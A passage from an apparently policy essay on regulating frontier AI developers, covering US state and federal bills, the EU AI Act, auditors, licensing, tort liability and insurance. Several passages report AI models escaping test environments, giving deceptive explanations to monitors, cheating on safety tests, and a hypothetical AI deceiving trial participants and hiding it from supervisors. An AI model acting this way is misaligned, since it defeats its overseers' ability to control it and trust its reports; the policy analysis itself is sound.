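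Developers also have a lot of influence over the wording of voluntary commitments. The first draft of Trump's June order on voluntary testing gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Companies wanted 14, and the final order allowed up to 30 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In August the government discussed rules for frontier models with the leading developers and kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Because the rulebook is private, the public cannot tell whether companies are following it.

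Companies seem to keep the promises that demand least of them, such as describing what their models can do. Keeping a promise to stop could make a company fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. OpenAI's pause in August is a partial exception. A promise may help a company like OpenAI act on worries it already has, particularly when its break-ins are widely reported in the press.

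A developer with little safety motivation has less reason to keep a promise once it becomes expensive. The main consequence of breaking it is some damage to the company's reputation, and Grok gained users during a scandal that would have ruined a more respectable product. Outside checks would at least make broken promises more visible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to arrange such reviews. The accord's auditors could do similar work at xAI, but xAI could ignore their findings, and developers that never signed the accord would not be audited at all.

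## Laws that require disclosure, audits and incident reports

Unlike an accord or summit pledge, a law can bind a developer that never agreed to it. The least restrictive of these laws let companies release models without approval but require them to publish safety documents, report dangerous incidents and sometimes undergo an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, so their compliance is weak evidence that these laws work. A better test is whether the laws change the conduct of a developer that would rather not comply.

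### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A federal draft uses the same thresholds, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies above them.

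The laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading control. Grok's images of undressed people would not meet this definition.

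SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

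| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

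New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing any model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, the only provision that would have required a developer to hold a model back, does not appear in the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker text partly to pressure from the technology industry.

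Illinois requires yearly independent audits under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. No other state does, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

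Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers would give up that market to avoid some paperwork, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard.

But companies with little revenue escape the fines for breaking these laws. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, yet the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Companies with little revenue are also the ones that could least afford to pay for a disaster.

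### Companies that write their own standards

The main weakness of all three laws is that the company writes the framework it has to follow. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights, but leaves the content to the developer. A company could write that it will consider a model dangerous only after experts have built a working weapon with its help, and that the chief executive will then decide what to do. It could follow this framework fully and release almost anything. The act sets no minimum standard for judging such a document, though a court might still object that it is not a real framework.

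A company can also change its framework, as xAI did when it dropped the thresholds in its draft. California's law would make such a change more visible, because it requires developers to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. But a developer could still drop a threshold and release the model weeks before explaining why.

The penalties might even encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to pause after a bad test breaks the law if it carries on, but it would run little risk of that if it promised only to "consider" pausing. Lawyers might therefore advise even a careful company to promise less.

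Illinois's audits leave most of this problem in place. They check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a reckless developer had followed a worthless framework. Audits are more useful against a developer that writes an impressive framework for show and then ignores it.

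The laws do at least force disclosure. Large developers covered by SB 53 must publish a framework, which some signatories of the Seoul commitments did not do. Once a bad framework is public, journalists, customers and legislators can compare it with better ones, and that will embarrass some companies into improving. Judging by the Grok scandal, xAI probably won't be one of them.

### Which incidents count, and whether to hide them

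The duty to report incidents under California's SB 53 is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or injury. Even if the stolen model were extremely dangerous, this part of the law would not require the developer to tell the state before someone was hurt.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted either. Nobody appears to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only other clause that might cover it concerns models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a test environment fits that description. OpenAI told the public anyway, but another developer might not have.

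Even when the law clearly requires a report, a company may prefer to hide the incident. Suppose that disclosing it would cost D in lost contracts and legal trouble, and that hiding it would lead to a penalty F as well if the truth came out, which happens with probability q. The company does better by hiding the incident if

q(F + D) < D

or, equivalently, if q is below D/(F + D). If disclosure costs $50 million and the penalty is California's maximum of $1 million, hiding pays unless the chance of discovery is above 98%. At Anthropic's revenue in May, $1 million was about 11 minutes' income. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue, the European maximum, would be about $1.4 billion for Anthropic, and hiding would pay only if the chance of discovery was below 3.4%. (The $50 million is invented, and a company caught lying might face other lawsuits too.)

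Outsiders cannot easily see how well California's rule is working. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and its emergency office must produce yearly summaries, with the companies' names removed, starting 1 January 2027.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can help bring hidden incidents to light. SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

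A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anthropic has many such employees, but a developer that hires nobody to manage these risks has hardly any, so the special protection covers the fewest people at the developers outsiders most need information about. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but an engineer who reports a danger that is not yet illegal has less protection.

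The new protection applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The list does not include journalists, although much of what the public knows about shortened tests at OpenAI came from employees who spoke to newspapers. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would improve the law and add little burden.

### The European Union's larger penalties

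The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumed that a model posed such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. European regulators can therefore examine whether a company has dealt with a risk adequately, whereas Californian regulators mainly check whether it has followed its own plan.

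Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse to sign must still follow the act, so a reluctant developer gains little by refusing if the act is enforced.

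The European Commission, the EU's executive, has only had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's last place in the July safety grades is based on evidence collected before the Commission had these powers, so it is a poor guide to how well they work.

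The Commission's first big case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the more careful companies. In October it asked them about the summer's break-ins, and it received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company.

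Any case will have to deal with the act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market, which would leave out the experimental models behind several of the break-ins. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources say that the break-ins could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

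The official's reading would be poorly suited to preventing accidents, because the act would cover a developer running a badly contained test only after the containment failed. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, whose duties cover risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the courts side with the companies, the act will do little about a developer that keeps its most dangerous models for its own use.

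Investigating the companies that admitted incidents could also discourage others from disclosing theirs. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta too, so the Commission has reason to question them. Lower fines for companies that disclose incidents promptly would make others less reluctant to come forward.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered stronger rules than the states have, but has passed none. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that under the draft, licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach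 $1 million per violation per day, so a company could not pay once and continue the violation. But the auditors would still be checking each company against its own plan.

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules, in revised form, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which deals with the problem of weak frameworks in three ways:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
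- *Independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed by the government, would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk.
- The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Penalties could reach $10 million a day. Trahan's summary also lists stolen weights and loss of control as reportable incidents without requiring that anyone be hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would much more easily count as one.

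Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he praises it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that verifiers can keep up as methods improve. Of all the American measures, this one would change an unwilling developer's conduct most, because following a worthless framework would no longer be enough. Its effect depends heavily on how demanding the minimum requirements are, and the bill leaves those to an official appointed by the commerce secretary.

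According to BillTrack50, the bill would require continuing assessments only from "very large" developers, those with even higher revenue and development spending. A smaller careless company could avoid them. The emergency power would not help against a developer whose precautions were poor but whose models posed no imminent danger. It would also give more discretion to the Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June. An order to fix a specific fault by a set date, with a right of appeal in court, would be less drastic and probably more useful.

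### Whether federal law should replace state law

A federal law can stop states from enforcing their own rules on the same subject. This is called *preemption*, and it has been harder to agree on than the safety rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws and threatened some states' broadband funding.

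The June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people use them. The ban would have lasted three years, and the federal audits and disclosure duties would have expired with it unless Congress renewed them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption of state law was so broad that the draft as written was worse than nothing. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

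Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI.

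This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier safety laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws have the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small businesses face little burden. All three also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent or stricter.

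Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made the opposing case on a panel with Schruers on 1 December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Fiefia withdrew his safety bill earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it.

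The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections has shifted the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal act. Illinois could then keep its audits, and other states could require more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have published their own outline, called SAFE AI.

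None of these plans is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan had not released her full text by the end of November, and the original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has wanted a light national standard that replaces state laws, so he may well veto a bill that lets stricter state laws survive. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

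For a reluctant developer, the content of the federal rules matters more than whether they replace state laws. A strict federal act with real verification would constrain the developer more than the three state laws do now, even if it fully preempted them. A weak act with full preemption would be the best outcome for the developer, because no state could then impose stricter rules.

### Paying private regulators

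If private bodies judge whether developers are safe, somebody has to pay them, and the method of payment may determine how thoroughly they check. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied this by adding private regulators to the earlier model in which AI companies race in pairs and copy those that do well.

A regulator in the model can be thorough or lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money because of what it spends on staff and tools. A lax one catches nobody and breaks even. Companies know which kind they face before they decide how careful to be, but the government cannot tell the two kinds apart. An unsafe company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

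The government can offer a regulator 1.2 units for each company in one of two ways. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches. Or it can pay for vigilance, which means paying every regulator but taking the money back if it finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour. These are the regulator's profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilance, thorough | Vigilance, lax |
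|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties can fail because the government pays only for results. A company that sees a thorough regulator behaves well, so the regulator catches nobody and takes a loss of 1. The regulator then stops investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. When Bova and colleagues simulated this, no regulator stayed thorough in the long run, and companies behaved as they would have without any regulators.

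Paying for vigilance works better because it rewards a regulator for deterring bad behaviour as well as for catching it. A company that adjusts to its regulator will be safe under a thorough one and unsafe under a lax one. The thorough regulator then earns 0.2, while the lax one has to return its payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 unit here. Many regulators in the simulations became thorough, but not all did. One reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one once companies are reliably safe, so regulators become complacent again. Bova and colleagues compare this danger to the case of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

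The last row is the worrying one if a developer is truly careless. If a company gains so much from speed that the risk of getting caught does not deter it, thorough regulators lose money under either scheme and give up. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it spares fast, low-risk work from needless rules. In their model, a government regulator equally good at detection would deter more unsafe companies but would also slow much more useful work. However, they find that over-regulation matters much less, and higher payments are justified, once disasters do large harm to outsiders.

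Illinois forbids paying auditors according to what they find, which rightly rules out both bounties for finding problems and bonuses for a clean report. But developers still choose their auditors, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators who they think will judge them favourably. Having a public agency assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer would remove most of the temptation to seek favourable judgments this way.

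Verifiers also need to face consequences when they miss a danger. The June draft would have shielded verification organisations from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm. But it removes a reason to be thorough, so the government would have to provide another, such as withdrawing fees or licences from verifiers that miss what they should have found.

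That requires a government able to discover what the verifiers missed, by testing some models itself and investigating incidents. Private verification can help a small public staff do more but cannot replace it. The penalty also has to hurt the developer. In the model, a company that gets caught is slowed down, which can make it lose the race. In Illinois, a large developer that broke its own framework would risk a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation and could continue at full speed while the attorney general sued.

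## Licences, liability, bans and public control

Unlike a disclosure law, a licensing law would bar a developer from selling a model until a regulator had approved it. Liability law would let the company sell without approval but make it pay for any harm, while under a ban or a public takeover the state would decide instead of the company. The state needs more knowledge and better judgement to use these tools than to run disclosure laws, and some of them would burden careful developers far more than careless ones.

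### From application to recall

OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to need a licence. In 2023 its head, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company favoured licensing requirements and risk assessments before release, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, also asked for a licensing regime. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that would let regulators audit any company applying for a licence.

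Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out how such a regime might work. They would reserve licences for the most dangerous AI work, much as governments license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares AI models to aircraft and would copy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He had thought such rules premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but Mythos convinced him that they had arrived. Put together, the two proposals would run roughly like this:

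1. A developer that wants to train a model above a set amount of computing power applies for a licence. It shows that it can protect the weights from theft, that it keeps a register of incidents and that it has assessed the risks of the training run.
2. A government agency or an authorised private body tests the model for four dangers: hacking, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
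3. The regulator approves the release or refuses it.
4. After release, the developer promptly reports incidents in those four areas, and the regulator can inspect its premises.
5. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, the regulator orders the developer to withdraw it, and can revoke the licence of a company that repeatedly breaks the rules.

A developer that withholds test results gains time under a disclosure law, but under a licensing law it cannot sell its model until it produces them. It therefore has to do enough safety work to get the licence, whatever its executives think of the danger. Governments could also penalise the executives themselves. Anderljung and colleagues mention that American securities regulators can bar people from running public companies, and a similar ban might worry an AI executive more than a fine on his company would.

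The United States has come close to adopting licensing. In May 2026, after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, according to National Law Review. The order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary.

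The main burden on careful developers would be delay. A 30-day review would use up a third of an American company's three-month lead over a foreign developer that didn't have to wait, though it would not put the company behind rivals facing the same review. New companies would find the paperwork hardest, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidising them. They also worry that regulators will defer to companies that know more than they do. This has happened in aviation, where the FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and grounded the aircraft only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

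Recall works well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. But a regulator cannot recall an open-weight model, so it would have to be surer of the model's safety before allowing its release. This stricter standard would help companies with closed models, and critics including Sacks suspect that this is partly its purpose, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

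A licence is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, and an AI model, unlike an aeroplane, may behave differently when it is being tested. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays an Axios report that the most advanced internal systems sometimes give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. A careless developer could act honestly and still receive official approval, which it could show to customers, because its model had learned to cheat on the test.

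### Models that never go on sale

A licence for release does not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily to write software, carry out long tasks and generate data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model.

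Keeping frontier models for internal use only may become normal. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future models. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that controlling the systems had become difficult or even impossible in some tests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course, in which companies would offer the models' abilities through limited services for businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

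Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it. But somebody could still steal the model, it could escape, as OpenAI's models did, or the company could use it to build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic rightly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

An internal model can also affect the outside world through what it produces. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is harmless, but a company could also sell software written by a model that no regulator had examined. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might use a model to create intellectual property without releasing the model.

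Requiring a licence only for release could make matters worse. The longer approval takes, the more a company gains by using its best model for internal research while the regulator examines an older one. Amodei's plan covers part of this gap, because it requires tests of every model above the computing threshold and includes automated research among the dangers. But it would let the government block only deployment. Unless the law counts internal use as deployment, officials could learn that a model was dangerous and have no power to stop the company from using it internally.

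Other laws already regulate dangerous things that nobody intends to sell. Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly. American laboratories that keep certain pathogens must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. A similar rule for AI would require a licence for training and internal use above the threshold. It would slow research at careful companies and let inspectors see their trade secrets, so it makes sense only for the few developers whose internal models could do great harm.

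### Negligence and strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would rely mainly on *tort law*, which lets people sue those who injure them, even without a contract. A regulator has to decide which precautions make AI safe, and nobody knows that yet. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability leaves that decision to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives them a financial reason to make it well.

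Under the ordinary standard, *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "don't build it" does not count. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to a car accident in which an SUV driver runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether he needed such a large car. A developer that ran all the usual tests would therefore probably owe nothing if a criminal got past its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

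Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. A developer would then have a reason to invent better precautions instead of copying what its competitors do. Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because it does not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

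van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think liability should support regulation and not replace it. Negligence law already gives developers some reason to worry. One of their examples is a company whose model writes a computer worm during a test, after which the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and a case can take years or even decades. Weil replies that legislators could announce strict liability in advance, since companies respond to the damages they expect to pay.

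The problem of proving what caused a harm is harder to solve by legislation. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose. With an altered open-weight model, the evidence might be on the attacker's computer. Some harms also involve too many steps for any court to trace. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, which pushes OpenAI to rush to release something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but nobody could successfully sue the company for it.

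### Charging for near misses

Neither negligence nor strict liability does much about disasters too costly for a company to pay for. Weil proposes charging companies for near misses through *punitive damages*, which are payments on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Courts would award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

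He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

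*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is all the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. Eₚ measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the company works to prevent this kind of injury, and Eₐ is the average of that measure across all the injuries. In the drug trial, Cₚ/Cₜ is 1/100, and Weil in effect sets Eₚ/Eₐ to 1. Libel by a chatbot would have a low Eₚ, since preventing libel does little to prevent a catastrophe.

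To see how this could change a company's decision, take the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Ordinary damages leave it with an expected loss of $1 billion, because the victims go without the other $9 trillion. Now suppose that near misses are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, so there is a 10% chance of one. After a near miss, a court could charge the company a hundredth of the missing $9 trillion, or $90 billion. The expected cost of that charge is

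0.1 × $90 billion = $9 billion.

Added to the original $1 billion, this raises the company's expected loss to $10 billion, the full expected cost to society, without any court having to collect $10 trillion. The shareholders who refused to spend $3 billion on a precaution would now approve it if it prevented near misses as well as the catastrophe.

The method fails if near misses are too rare. If they were only five times as likely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the company is worth. According to Weil, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. The most worrying AI system might give no warning, because it would behave well until it could do serious damage. The threat of damages is also weakest against small developers,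 since a start-up worth $10 billion could not pay $90 billion.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and says this is why the formula must give heavy weight to the link between the two. That link would be very hard to estimate, and so would N, because experts disagree enormously about the risk of catastrophe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that juries only need to be roughly right on average. He also argues that regulators have to estimate the same risks, but earlier and with less evidence. Both points are fair, though a jury that has just heard about a frightening near miss may not err equally in both directions.

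American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss would be constitutional. The multiple in the drug trial is 200. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that nobody has used punitive damages in this way, and that small harms closely related to the catastrophe may be hard to find. Legislators could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

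### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement would take effect before anyone was hurt. Weil would require developers to insure both the training and the release of their models, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy could not legally go ahead, so the insurer would in effect issue a licence with its own money at stake. This could restrain an executive who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction, because the price would depend on the insurer's opinion of the risk rather than the executive's.

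The main problem is that insurers cannot offer enough cover. Weil's understanding in 2024 was that the largest insurance policies of any kind covered about $10 billion, and cover for AI is much smaller. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of one AI insurer said that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

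Many insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. They particularly fear many claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

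Barring products that nobody will insure would keep out careful developers as well as reckless ones, because insurers also refuse cover when they have no record of past catastrophes to base a price on.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the question, distinguishes good insurance requirements from bad ones. A bad requirement would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price and wait to see what went wrong. The largest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by using a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A good requirement would cover only catastrophes, apply to a few major developers and forbid such captives. Trout's model for this is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases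 premiums partly on what it finds.

He would prefer the developers to own the insurer together, as a *mutual*, because members have good reason to watch each other. This might be a good check on a careless developer, since its rivals understand the technology and would have to help pay for its mistakes. But if membership were compulsory and the mutual could refuse applicants, established companies could use it to keep out competitors. A right of appeal to a regulator would reduce that danger.

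Insurance would also be expensive at first. Trout expects that insurers, if they cover catastrophic AI risks at all, will charge more than 10% of the insured amount each year. At 10%, a $10 billion policy would cost $1 billion a year, which is about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May rate and 20 times the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that billions of dollars of cover could be available by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but that the worst risks will still need other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer or government support.

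Oxford Law Blogs (2025) outlines a scheme in which rival developers would jointly pay any damages that one of them could not afford. Riskier companies would pay more, and regulators could estimate risk from a company's computing power and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to obtain, but they measure a company's size better than its carelessness, so a large, careful developer might pay for harm caused by a small, reckless one.

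*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they pose. But officials would need to estimate that risk accurately, and one of the main attractions of liability was that it did not depend on what officials know.

### The case for a ban

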